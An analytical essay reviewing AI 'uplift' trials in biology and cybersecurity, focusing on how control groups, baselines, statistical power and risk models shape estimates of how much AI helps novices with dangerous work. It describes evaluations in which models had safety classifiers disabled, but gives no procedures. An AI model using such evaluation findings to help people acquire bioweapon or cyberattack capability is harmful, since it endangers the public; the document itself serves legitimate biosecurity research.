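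People with laboratory experience disagree about how much tacit skill ordinary lab work requires. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination and first-year university knowledge are enough for most of the work. The reader may be right about routine work, but trained people easily forget how long their training took.

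Most of the evidence for the barrier predates AI assistants. It shows that documents weren't enough, but documents can't answer questions, and Collins's scientists did learn from phone calls. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that coaching by AI would fail. Even excellent advice from a model doesn't establish that coaching would succeed, because a novice still has to carry the advice out. Hands-on trials can test this directly, though the first ones were small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which three of five beginners with an AI model completed a routine task at the first attempt, compared with one of five with only the internet.

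On balance, the history best fits Dennis's view that tacit knowledge usually delays people rather than stopping them. The delay is probably longest when a project needs several specialists to work together, because one person can't acquire a team's experience by practising alone. The older cases can't show how much AI shortens the delay.

### How people pass on skill

Hobbyist communities and AI systems both use several channels to pass on skill, but they are good at different ones.

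| Channel | What a learner gets | What a learner can miss | From a hobbyist community | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Facts and steps | Whatever the writer forgot or left out | Guides, build diaries, old discussions | Explanations that fit the user's situation |
| Video | The movement, the pace and what a good result looks like | Mistakes in the learner's own work | Many recordings of builds and flights | Help finding and understanding videos |
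| Question and answer | Advice on a particular problem | Problems the learner hasn't noticed | Replies from people who may have had the same problem | Immediate replies at any hour |
| Working beside someone | Correction during the work | Little, if the other person is skilled and willing | Clubs and community labs, where they exist | No physical presence, though some systems can watch through a camera |
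| Kits and finished tools | A result without all the skill behind it | How to repair or adapt the tool | Free software and shared designs | New software, but no hardware |

AI systems do best with text and questions and answers, but a person has to notice a problem before asking about it. Visitors to the laser laboratories missed important details because they did not know what to ask, and chatbot users can have the same trouble. A beginner who thinks everything is going well won't report a mistake, but an experienced person at the next bench may see it without being asked.

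A camera could give an AI system some of this advantage. While designing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues let volunteers try a voice and video assistant. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to text, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect observer can only describe a movement, and the learner still has to practise it.

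Kits and finished tools, such as drone autopilots, reduce the skill a person needs. Amateur biologists have fewer of these. Olvera describes automated laboratories that already contain some of their experts' skill, but experts have to recalibrate them for each new kind of work. Even the most sceptical biosecurity specialists Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots might eventually make expertise much easier to transfer.

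Drone hobbyists help each other mostly online, so AI can replace more of that help than of the help a rocketry mentor or a community lab gives in person.

### What this means for measuring uplift

Romero-Severson and colleagues separate knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", which they define as a gain in practical skill large enough for a beginner to perform a complex task competently. An AI system can produce a lot of knowledge-based uplift and little real uplift, as in these invented results.

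| Invented test of the same procedure | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering written questions about it | 40% | 80% | 40 percentage points |
| Carrying it out | 10% | 13% | 3 percentage points |

Somebody who saw only the written test would greatly overestimate what the users could now do. A written test can also underestimate uplift. If the control group can look up every answer, the test will show no uplift, even though the AI system might have helped people in the laboratory find out why an attempt failed.

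The first studies of AI and biological risk tested only information and planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four of them. The earliest did not compare AI with internet access. Two later ones, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift over internet access, and the fourth reported "minor uplift" without full details. The models tested are now old, but even a much larger gain from a newer model would be a gain in planning only.

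The choice of control group can also distort a hands-on test. If a 1971 uplift trial on building a TEA laser had limited its control group to published papers, probably nobody in that group would have succeeded, judging by Collins's interviews. An AI system that only replaced a phone call to someone with a working laser might then have looked like a huge advance, although laboratories were already making such calls all the time.

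Any trial has this weakness if people normally learn the skill from other people and the control group has nobody to ask. If the trial also bans video, the control group loses the easiest way to see the task done properly.

The length of a trial also affects how much AI appears to help. Suppose, with invented figures, that beginners need ten weeks to learn a technique alone and six weeks with AI. After eight weeks, everyone with AI would have succeeded and nobody else would have. After twelve weeks, everyone in both groups would have succeeded. AI would have saved four weeks in both trials, but readers who saw only the success rates would draw opposite conclusions about whether it helped. In the Los Alamos pilot, at least one more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, so a single attempt would have understated what both groups could do.

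Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, because a trial can't detect much uplift if most people succeed without AI. Such tasks make sense for testing whether AI can help at all, but they are a poor way to estimate how much it usually helps, since researchers would have chosen them partly because people fail at them alone. They suggest that a time limit could make an easier task hard enough, but then a modest saving of time can look like the difference between failure and success.

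## What control groups in published trials were allowed to use

Most published uplift trials let their control groups use the internet but gave them no one to ask for help. This resembles the situation of a beginner working alone, but it leaves out much of what a drone forum, a rocketry mentor or a community lab provides. The rules also differ between trials. In one laboratory study, a specialist stepped in when participants got stuck, while in another, the researchers blocked even email.

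### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It was the largest public trial of its kind when the results appeared in February 2026. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial and recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so they probably knew more theory than the average member of the public.

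The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus in a laboratory. The main outcome was how many people completed all three of the five tasks that were considered core.

All participants had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to work out what the equipment was for, find a procedure, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

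The internet group could use search engines, videos, scientific databases, online courses and textbooks. Its members could read forums, question-and-answer sites and social media, but couldn't post, comment or vote. The researchers blocked chat rooms, messaging apps and email because someone at the other end might have helped the participants. They also blocked AI models, including the AI summaries in some search engines' results.

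The AI group had the same restricted internet access, plus the models that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic offered in mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group was supposed to study the subject outside the sessions, which ruled out asking people they knew who worked in labs.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The group with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks.

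| Task, broadly described | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up in handling small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding against 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and was significant. But excluding people after random assignment can leave groups that no longer match, so the figures for all 153 participants are more reliable.

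AI seemed to help people get further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. They used a statistical model to estimate the probability that AI helped people progress, which ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. That progress matters if the people who got further would have finished with more time, but an eight-week trial can't show whether they would have.

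Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group sent its models an average of 23 prompts per person per day, but 40% of its members never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The AI group's opinion of how much AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

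Watching someone do the work seems to have helped these beginners at least as much as reading an explanation, and a community lab lets people watch in person.

People traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, because it depends partly on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI. In the dispute over tacit knowledge, this supports the view that lacking it often delays people rather than stopping them, at least for a basic skill. Success rates on other tasks were much lower, and there the internet alone was not enough for most beginners in the time they had.

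The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so 6.6% is not the success rate of an ordinary person with a web browser. The control group had the room and equipment that a community lab offers, but not the people.

### Wrong advice from older models

The AI models in the trial had done well on written biology tests, but their users did no better than the internet group on the main outcome. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models were part of the reason. A lack of practical skill among the users may also have contributed.

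A team from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

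According to the notebooks, only 29 people's last attempts used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole AI group. The 41% may overstate participants' practical skill, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, many of the failures clearly began with a bad choice made at the computer.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better. They think future trials could find more uplift. An experienced person watching the participants work might also have noticed some of the wrong choices, but neither group had one.

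Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, as one of its researchers noted in a post for METR, and participants received two of them partway through. Later models have since surpassed them all, so the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with AI in December 2026. Its results for the internet group should stay useful for longer, because they didn't depend on the models' capabilities.

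### Help from an expert at Los Alamos

In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave five of them, chosen at random, ChatGPT o1 as well as internet access. The other five could use any online material that didn't involve AI, including some that Active Site had ruled out. The researchers kept participants apart because they had in mind someone acting alone or nearly alone.

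A specialist offered help to anyone in either group who got stuck. The researchers wanted each person to get through as much of the procedure as possible, to see where the difficulties were. The specialist also briefly advised people who had to start a second attempt.

On the first attempt, three people succeeded with AI and one without it. After second attempts, the totals were four and three. A final laboratory test then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without it. The apparent advantage of AI therefore shrank from two people to one, in groups so small that one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

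Romero-Severson and colleagues chose to help participants who were stuck, so they warn against treating the control group's fairly good results as a true baseline. With an expert on call, the control group was closer to newcomers at a community lab than to beginners working alone. Both groups had this help, so the pilot can't show how much difference it made.

### Larger gains on computers and paper

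AI has made a bigger difference when participants only had to answer questions or write plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants had non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with AI or without it.

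The control group could use web search and other sources of information but no AI, and had to use a search setting that leaves out AI summaries. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls by the study's own measure, which is probably an odds ratio.

The novices with AI also beat specialists on three of the four problem sets that had specialist scores. The specialists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI and help from colleagues. Scientists normally consult colleagues, so these scores measure one person's knowledge and search skills rather than what a research group can do.

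On one long task, the researchers gave the novices the published paper that the problem was based on. Beginners would otherwise have had to find the paper themselves, so providing it probably reduced the measured benefit of AI. AI models working alone also often did better than the novices who were using them, which suggests that many participants weren't getting the best available help.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this study with the Active Site trial and suggests that AI may help people much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is probably right, but the two studies had different participants and tasks. The bad choices that SecureBio and RAND found in the laboratory trial were also mistakes in digital work, so mid-2025 models could evidently do well on one computer task and badly on another.

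The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, also compared AI with the internet in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a virology procedure as non-experts with the internet alone. AISI tested this in a laboratory rather than relying only on graders' opinions of the text.

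Transformer also reports AISI's finding that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is harder to interpret as uplift because success with AI means little without a success rate for novices who don't have it. More than half of Active Site's internet group, for example, succeeded at cell culture without AI.

AISI has paid for similar work on hacking. For RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people took part in a randomized trial between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND designed the trial to measure how much AI helps people less skilled than expert security researchers.

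Gupta and colleagues divided their participants into three groups. The control group wrote a plan using a traditional search engine and no AI, the second group wrote one with AI, and the third wrote one without AI on the first day and improved it with AI on the second. Radiological weapons were the only field with material uplift.

A weakness of the revision comparison is that nobody came back on the second day to improve a plan without AI. Part of any improvement could have come from a night's sleep and another chance to search. A hobbyist who posted a draft and read the replies would also have had that second chance. The test of writing from scratch avoids this problem because it compares different people at the same stage.

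### The first studies, from 2024

The older planning studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they used models that are now several generations old. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students answered written questions. Half of each group had only the internet and what they already knew, while the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

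Only the experts received a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the study can't show whether experts benefit more than students. Participants worked individually in supervised sessions of up to five hours. OpenAI acknowledged that people working in groups might have performed differently.

RAND's 2024 red-team study randomly assigned small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. There were 15 teams of several types. Experts judged how workable the plans were, and RAND found no significant difference between the two conditions. The models dated from summer 2023.

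For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put people in pairs for six-hour planning exercises. Some pairs had only the web, and others also had a Llama 3 model with hundreds of relevant scientific papers loaded into it. Meta found no significant uplift and judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to biological or chemical attacks.

The control groups in these two team studies were less isolated than later ones, because participants could talk to a teammate. But talking to one other person for an afternoon is much less help than belonging to a club where somebody has probably made the same mistake before.

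### Newer trials from AI companies

AI companies report some newer trials in the system cards and technical reports they publish with their models. Anthropic's recent trials have included people with doctoral-level training in biology. In the late 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, such experts scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports average scores on written planning exercises of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

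These participants resemble some members of community labs more than Active Site's beginners did, since many amateur biologists have science degrees. But the participants worked on paper and without colleagues, so their scores don't show what a trained amateur with AI would achieve in a lab.

The technology company Reflection describes one of the newest published trials in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model. The trial had 20 participants, and the comparison group used Kimi K3, another developer's AI model, rather than the internet alone.

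Comparing a new model with an existing one helps a company decide whether releasing the new model would add to what people can already get from AI. It doesn't measure how much AI as a whole has added to amateurs' abilities, because the trial would find no difference if both models helped beginners by the same large amount.

### A robot dog

Published uplift trials have concentrated on biology and computer security, and they provide little evidence about the kind of hardware drone hobbyists use. Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Project Fetch* is probably the nearest comparison. Eight Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise formed two teams of four, and each team tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. One team could use Anthropic's model Claude, while the other could use the internet but no AI.

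The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long. The work resembled a drone project in that participants had to connect a computer to a commercial machine, read its sensors and write software to control it.

In this case, AI mainly helped the team work faster. A test that recorded only whether each team finished each task would have found a difference of one task and missed most of the benefit. But with only two teams, one good programmer or one unlucky decision could have changed the result. The participants also worked for an AI company, and people who use AI every day may be unusually slow without it.

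The team without Claude had colleagues, a shared project and permission to talk, all of which Active Site's internet group lacked. But it had nobody who knew robot dogs, whereas a beginner with a new drone can often find someone who knows the machine on a forum.

### What each control group had

The table compares the control groups. "Probably" means that the rules allowed general internet use without mentioning that particular resource.

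| Trial | Search | Video | Reading forums | Asking people | Expert help | Another AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not each other | When stuck | No |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | No |
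| OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Probably | Probably | No | No | No |
| RAND, 2024 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Teammates | Unclear | No |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Yes | Probably | Probably | One teammate | Unclear | No |
| *Project Fetch* | Yes | Probably | Probably | Teammates | Unclear | No |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Kimi K3 |

No published trial appears to have given its control group a working hobbyist community, with experienced members who answer questions and watch newcomers work. Some trials provided parts of one. Active Site's participants could read what forum members had written to other people, the Los Alamos beginners had a specialist nearby, and RAND's planners could consult one another.

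Some trials may have allowed their control groups more resources but never been published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts in interviews, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Published papers also often omit details of their methods because of safety concerns. Withholding sensitive information about the tasks is understandable, but there is much less reason to omit whether participants could ask a friend.

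Cost may be part of the explanation. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to the researcher who wrote about it for METR. Most of that cost is fixed, so testing another AI model on participants already there is fairly easy. Adding a hobbyist community would be harder, because the organisers would need experienced people willing to spend weeks helping strangers and would have to decide what help they could give.

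### Should control groups be able to ask for help?

Critics of the Active Site design object that a determined beginner would do more than read forums, and would also post questions, send messages and email specialists. If a trial is meant to measure what AI adds in the real world, removing these options makes the control group unrealistically weak. Some critics would let both groups use every realistic source of help and give only one of them AI.

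Paskov and colleagues likewise count a control group that doesn't represent the relevant alternative to AI among the threats to a study's validity.

Researchers do not have to block human help to isolate the effect of AI, though this is the usual defence for blocking it. If both groups could ask people for help, AI would still be the only thing the researchers had given to only one group, and random assignment would still make the comparison fair.

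The defence makes more sense on practical grounds. Human help is uneven, and in a small trial one participant who found a patient virologist could noticeably change the result. If 153 people took the same five tasks to the same few forums, the later ones would find their questions already answered, which would spoil the comparison. Forum members might also reply with text from a chatbot, and they would be helping with an experiment they had never agreed to join.

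Another defence is that some people do work alone. Active Site set out to simulate a novice learning laboratory skills without outside assistance, and Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their participants apart for much the same reason. Someone planning harm might also avoid asking questions that could arouse suspicion, and a read-only forum is a fairly realistic resource for that person.

This defence works only if readers apply the result to isolated people. The figures can't be applied to a community lab member, who could ask other people for help with or without AI. Whether AI adds less for that member depends on whether it provides the same help as other people do, as these invented success rates show.

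| Invented situation | Without AI | With AI | AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody to ask | 10% | 25% | 15 percentage points |
| A mentor, and AI mostly repeats the mentor's advice | 25% | 30% | 5 percentage points |
| A mentor, and the mentor catches AI's mistakes | 25% | 50% | 25 percentage points |

AI and a good forum probably give much of the same help with common beginners' problems, which would put many hobbyists in the second row. But the third row is also plausible. Active Site's participants often couldn't tell when a model was wrong, and the reanalysis found that wrong choices ruined many attempts. A mentor who recognised bad advice could have made the same models much more useful, though this benefit should shrink as models make fewer mistakes.

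The published trials can't show which row is closest to the truth, because none of them tested AI both with and without a knowledgeable person to ask. They support a narrower claim about people working alone or with a few other beginners. Many people in the historical record had more help than that. Myanmar's resistance fighters learned to use drones partly from specialist units, and Ukraine's volunteers solved problems in group chats with people they knew. A trial that kept participants from talking to anyone would be poor evidence of what AI might add for such groups.

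## Estimating what AI adds

If no trial has included a hobbyist community, an evaluator has to take a trial with a weaker control group and estimate how a stronger control group would change the result. The arithmetic is easy, but small trials leave a lot of uncertainty, and success rates don't measure everything AI might change.

### From two success rates to an estimate

The Active Site trial found its clearest difference in cell culture. With AI, 53 of 77 people succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 who had only the internet (55.3%). That is a difference of about 14 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 1.25.

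Both figures are estimates from a limited number of people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives a 95% confidence interval for each, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. The interval is −1.8 to 28.1 points for the difference and 0.97 to 1.62 for the ratio, so AI might have helped a great deal or not at all.

Suppose the comparison group had been beginners at a friendly community lab, and 65% of them had succeeded without AI. Nobody has measured this, and the 65% is invented to show the arithmetic.

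| Comparison group | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (observed) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | about 1.25 |
| Community lab (invented) | 65% | 68.8% | 3.8 points | about 1.06 |

The AI group's result is the same in both rows, but the stronger baseline removes almost three-quarters of the difference.

The invented row compares someone who has AI but no lab members to ask with someone who can ask them but has no AI, so it doesn't show what AI would add for a member of the lab.

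A stronger baseline also makes uplift harder to detect. By a standard formula, a trial would need a little over 200 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a true gain of 13.5 points, and about 2,600 in each to have the same chance of detecting a gain of 3.8 points. Both figures assume a one-sided test at the 5% level, as Active Site's did. So even if researchers could find enough mentors for a hobbyist control group, they might not be able to afford enough participants.

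### The cost of misjudging the baseline

Researchers have to guess the control group's success rate before a trial starts, because the guess determines how many people they recruit. Active Site's planners used pilot simulations to set their assumptions, and a separate survey collected forecasts from subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events).

| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
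|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners' rates would have meant about 14 successes without AI and 31 with it. The trial produced five and four.

The planners assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But they assumed that 58.5% would succeed at assembling DNA and 42% at producing a low-risk virus, and only 18% and 12% did. The published paper describes success at cell culture as much higher than anticipated. It may have been higher than expected by people who thought the task required a mentor, but it was close to the planners' own figure.

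The mistake removed most of the trial's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With about 75 people per group, the planners expected 90% power to detect the gain they had assumed. But the internet group's success rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, or a rise to about 12%, so it would probably have missed the effect if AI had nearly doubled the success rate. It had about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17%. By the same formula as before, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people per group.

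The main result was a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Someone who saw only this ratio might conclude that the trial taught us almost nothing.

The absolute difference, −1.4 points with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, is more informative. It makes the 15-point gain the forecasters expected look very unlikely, and the planners' gain of almost 22 points even less likely. When hardly anyone succeeds, a trial can rule out a large absolute gain and still leave the ratio very uncertain.

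The trial also measured a baseline that people had been arguing about. In a post for METR, one of the researchers wrote that the result surprised most of the forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The researcher added that a later trial would have clearer implications if it found, say, a 15-percentage-point gain. We can calculate that such a gain would more than triple the success rate only because the trial measured the baseline, which was 6.6%.

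### Getting more from few successes

Completion times distinguish someone who succeeded in the third week from someone who succeeded on the last day, which a yes-or-no result after eight weeks does not. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, and half of the internet group by about day 45. The average time over a 53-day period was 33 days with AI and 39 without, counting people who never succeeded as having taken all 53 days.

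That six-day difference was statistically significant, but it is only a rough measure of speed, because participants could work on several tasks at once and chose how to divide their time.

Partial progress is informative when few people finish, but the AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, so an early lead can carry through to later steps. Some early steps were also easy, such as requesting materials, which counted even if the materials were wrong.

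The researchers also built a pooled model, which combines the results of all five tasks so that estimates for tasks with few successes also draw on data from the others. It accounts for differences between tasks and in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (under the model, the true value has a 95% chance of being in this range). The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. The upper limit of 2.62 also appears in the main result by coincidence.

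This is probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests that AI gave modest help. But the researchers decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had succeeded, which gave them more freedom than a plan made in advance would have. The four versions of the model they tried did give broadly similar pooled estimates. Pooling also can't fix a weak baseline, because the 1.42 is still relative to people who had nobody to ask.

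A null result, one with no significant difference, therefore doesn't show that AI adds nothing. In this trial, it shows that mid-2025 models didn't make novices who worked alone for eight weeks much more likely, in absolute terms, to finish the core tasks. The METR post suggests that trials like this may underestimate what AI can do outside them, because many participants are slow to learn to use it well and other people may later build better tools around the same model.

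### Stating the comparison

Researchers who run uplift studies know that their results depend on the control group. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts for the RAND-led interviews and spoke to 16 of them in July and August 2025. The 16 studies they discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

The interviewees found it difficult to choose a control group because AI doesn't replace a single older tool. People use it along with search engines, specialist software and colleagues, and some of those tools now contain AI themselves. The experts suggested several conventions:

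- State which earlier technology or way of working the AI is supposed to displace.
- Where possible, use standard sets of permitted resources for common settings, such as academic research or professional services.
- Choose the control group and the baseline to match the decision that the result will inform.

These suggestions are sensible, but they come from a small group. Most of the interviewees worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company. None of their example settings is a hobbyist community. An evaluator who adopted a standard set for academic research, for instance, might give the control group journal articles but leave out the forum where amateurs solve their problems.

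One interviewee also warned that studies have to limit which routes to a harmful outcome they examine. Finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. People also often confuse users' current skill with AI and the skill they would have with the same model after a few more years of practice. A trial measures current skill, but a company deciding whether to release a model often needs to know how skilled users would become.

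*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns similar concerns into 33 guidelines and a template for reporting results. The template asks researchers to name the population and task, the AI system, the estimated effect and its interval, the human outcome, the counterfactual and the length of the study. Applied to cell culture in the Active Site trial, it gives something like this:

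*Among novices in a fully equipped laboratory, access to mid-2025 models from three companies changed the success rate at cell culture by an estimated 13.6 percentage points (−1.8 to 28.1), compared with internet access and nobody to ask, over eight weeks.*

That is a clumsy sentence, but it is hard to misread as a claim about people who belong to a community lab.

The guidelines also set a strict standard for new claims about AI's effects, requiring a p-value below 0.005. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect. The cell-culture result had a p-value of 0.059, or 0.025 among people who attended regularly, so neither would meet the standard.

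A strict standard reduces false alarms, but it also makes a small trial more likely to miss real uplift, and for a dangerous capability that may be the worse mistake. Reporting effect sizes and intervals, as the guidelines recommend, instead of only whether a result is significant, partly addresses this. The guidelines are still a proposal, and nobody has tested whether following them improves studies.

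### From success rates to expected harm

A success rate in a laboratory isn't a measure of harm. Risk models try to connect the two, and the most detailed published example is about cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In simplified form, each model multiplies four factors:

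expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help. They used police and government figures, security companies' data, past cases and an expert's review. Much of the data came from the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI.

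The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describes a test of the expert review. The team secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer in one field.

The next step was to estimate how AI changes each factor. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They considered AI systems of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest task it could complete on a standard test. For every factor and level of ability, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

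Repeating this for all nine models would have taken too much of the experts' time, so for the other eight the team had a language model play five different experts. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

With the best AI of autumn 2025, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models. The largest proportional increase was in the model of phishing by amateurs, which is the closest to a hobbyist baseline. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language model reasoned that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But some of the apparent drop came from the language model's tendency to give narrower and more symmetrical uncertainty ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average.

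Human judgement had problems too. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the no-AI figure, which the expert seems to have ignored. On the one model that both humans and the language model assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases in total harm than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Much of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Still, people can use the models to see which estimate they disagree about. Someone who thinks the estimated number of amateur attackers is too low can raise it and see how much the result changes.

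### People an average leaves out

Murray and colleagues separate "efficacy uplift", a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. A trial like Active Site's can measure something like efficacy uplift but not volume uplift, because the researchers recruit and pay the participants. The example below uses invented figures.

| Invented factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
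|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| Attempts each per year | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Success rate | 2% | 2.5% | 1.25 |
| Successes per year | 4 | 15 | 3.75 |

A trial could find that AI raises the success rate by half a percentage point, while the number of successes almost quadruples because more people try. People might try because AI makes a project look easier, even if it helps them only slightly once they start. Cheap kits and free software can have the same effect, so a hobbyist baseline should include how many people attempt something as well as how many could do it. Trials don't measure how many people would make an attempt, and surveys of hobbyists mostly count people with harmless aims.

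An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 novices are unusually capable, and that AI raises their success rate from 10% to 60% but does nothing for anyone else. The average gain would be half a percentage point. A random group of 77 novices would have a 46% chance of including none of the capable ones.

For the cell culture task, the Active Site researchers checked whether AI helped some kinds of participants more than others. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed, but the researchers found no sign that AI helped them more than it helped others. Prior experience with biology or AI also made no clear difference to how much AI helped. These checks could have detected a broad pattern, but not a handful of exceptional people. The other core tasks had too few successes for these checks. The limit on prior laboratory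 experience would also have excluded many keen amateurs.

Paskov and colleagues note that safety decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than on the average user. Researchers can't recruit the people they are most worried about, so they use students or professionals, who may be less determined and have different skills.

The average is still useful for estimating how many more people could do something. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes an earlier estimate of how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to do advanced work with viruses. That calculation needs a difference in percentage points rather than a risk ratio.

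### When both groups succeed

If nearly everyone succeeds without AI, measured uplift has to be small. In Active Site's warm-up task, 78% of the internet group succeeded, so AI could have added at most 22 percentage points, and the ratio of success rates could not have gone much above 1.3. This limit is just a nuisance for researchers when the skill is harmless, but for a dangerous skill it would mean that AI added little because the danger was already high.

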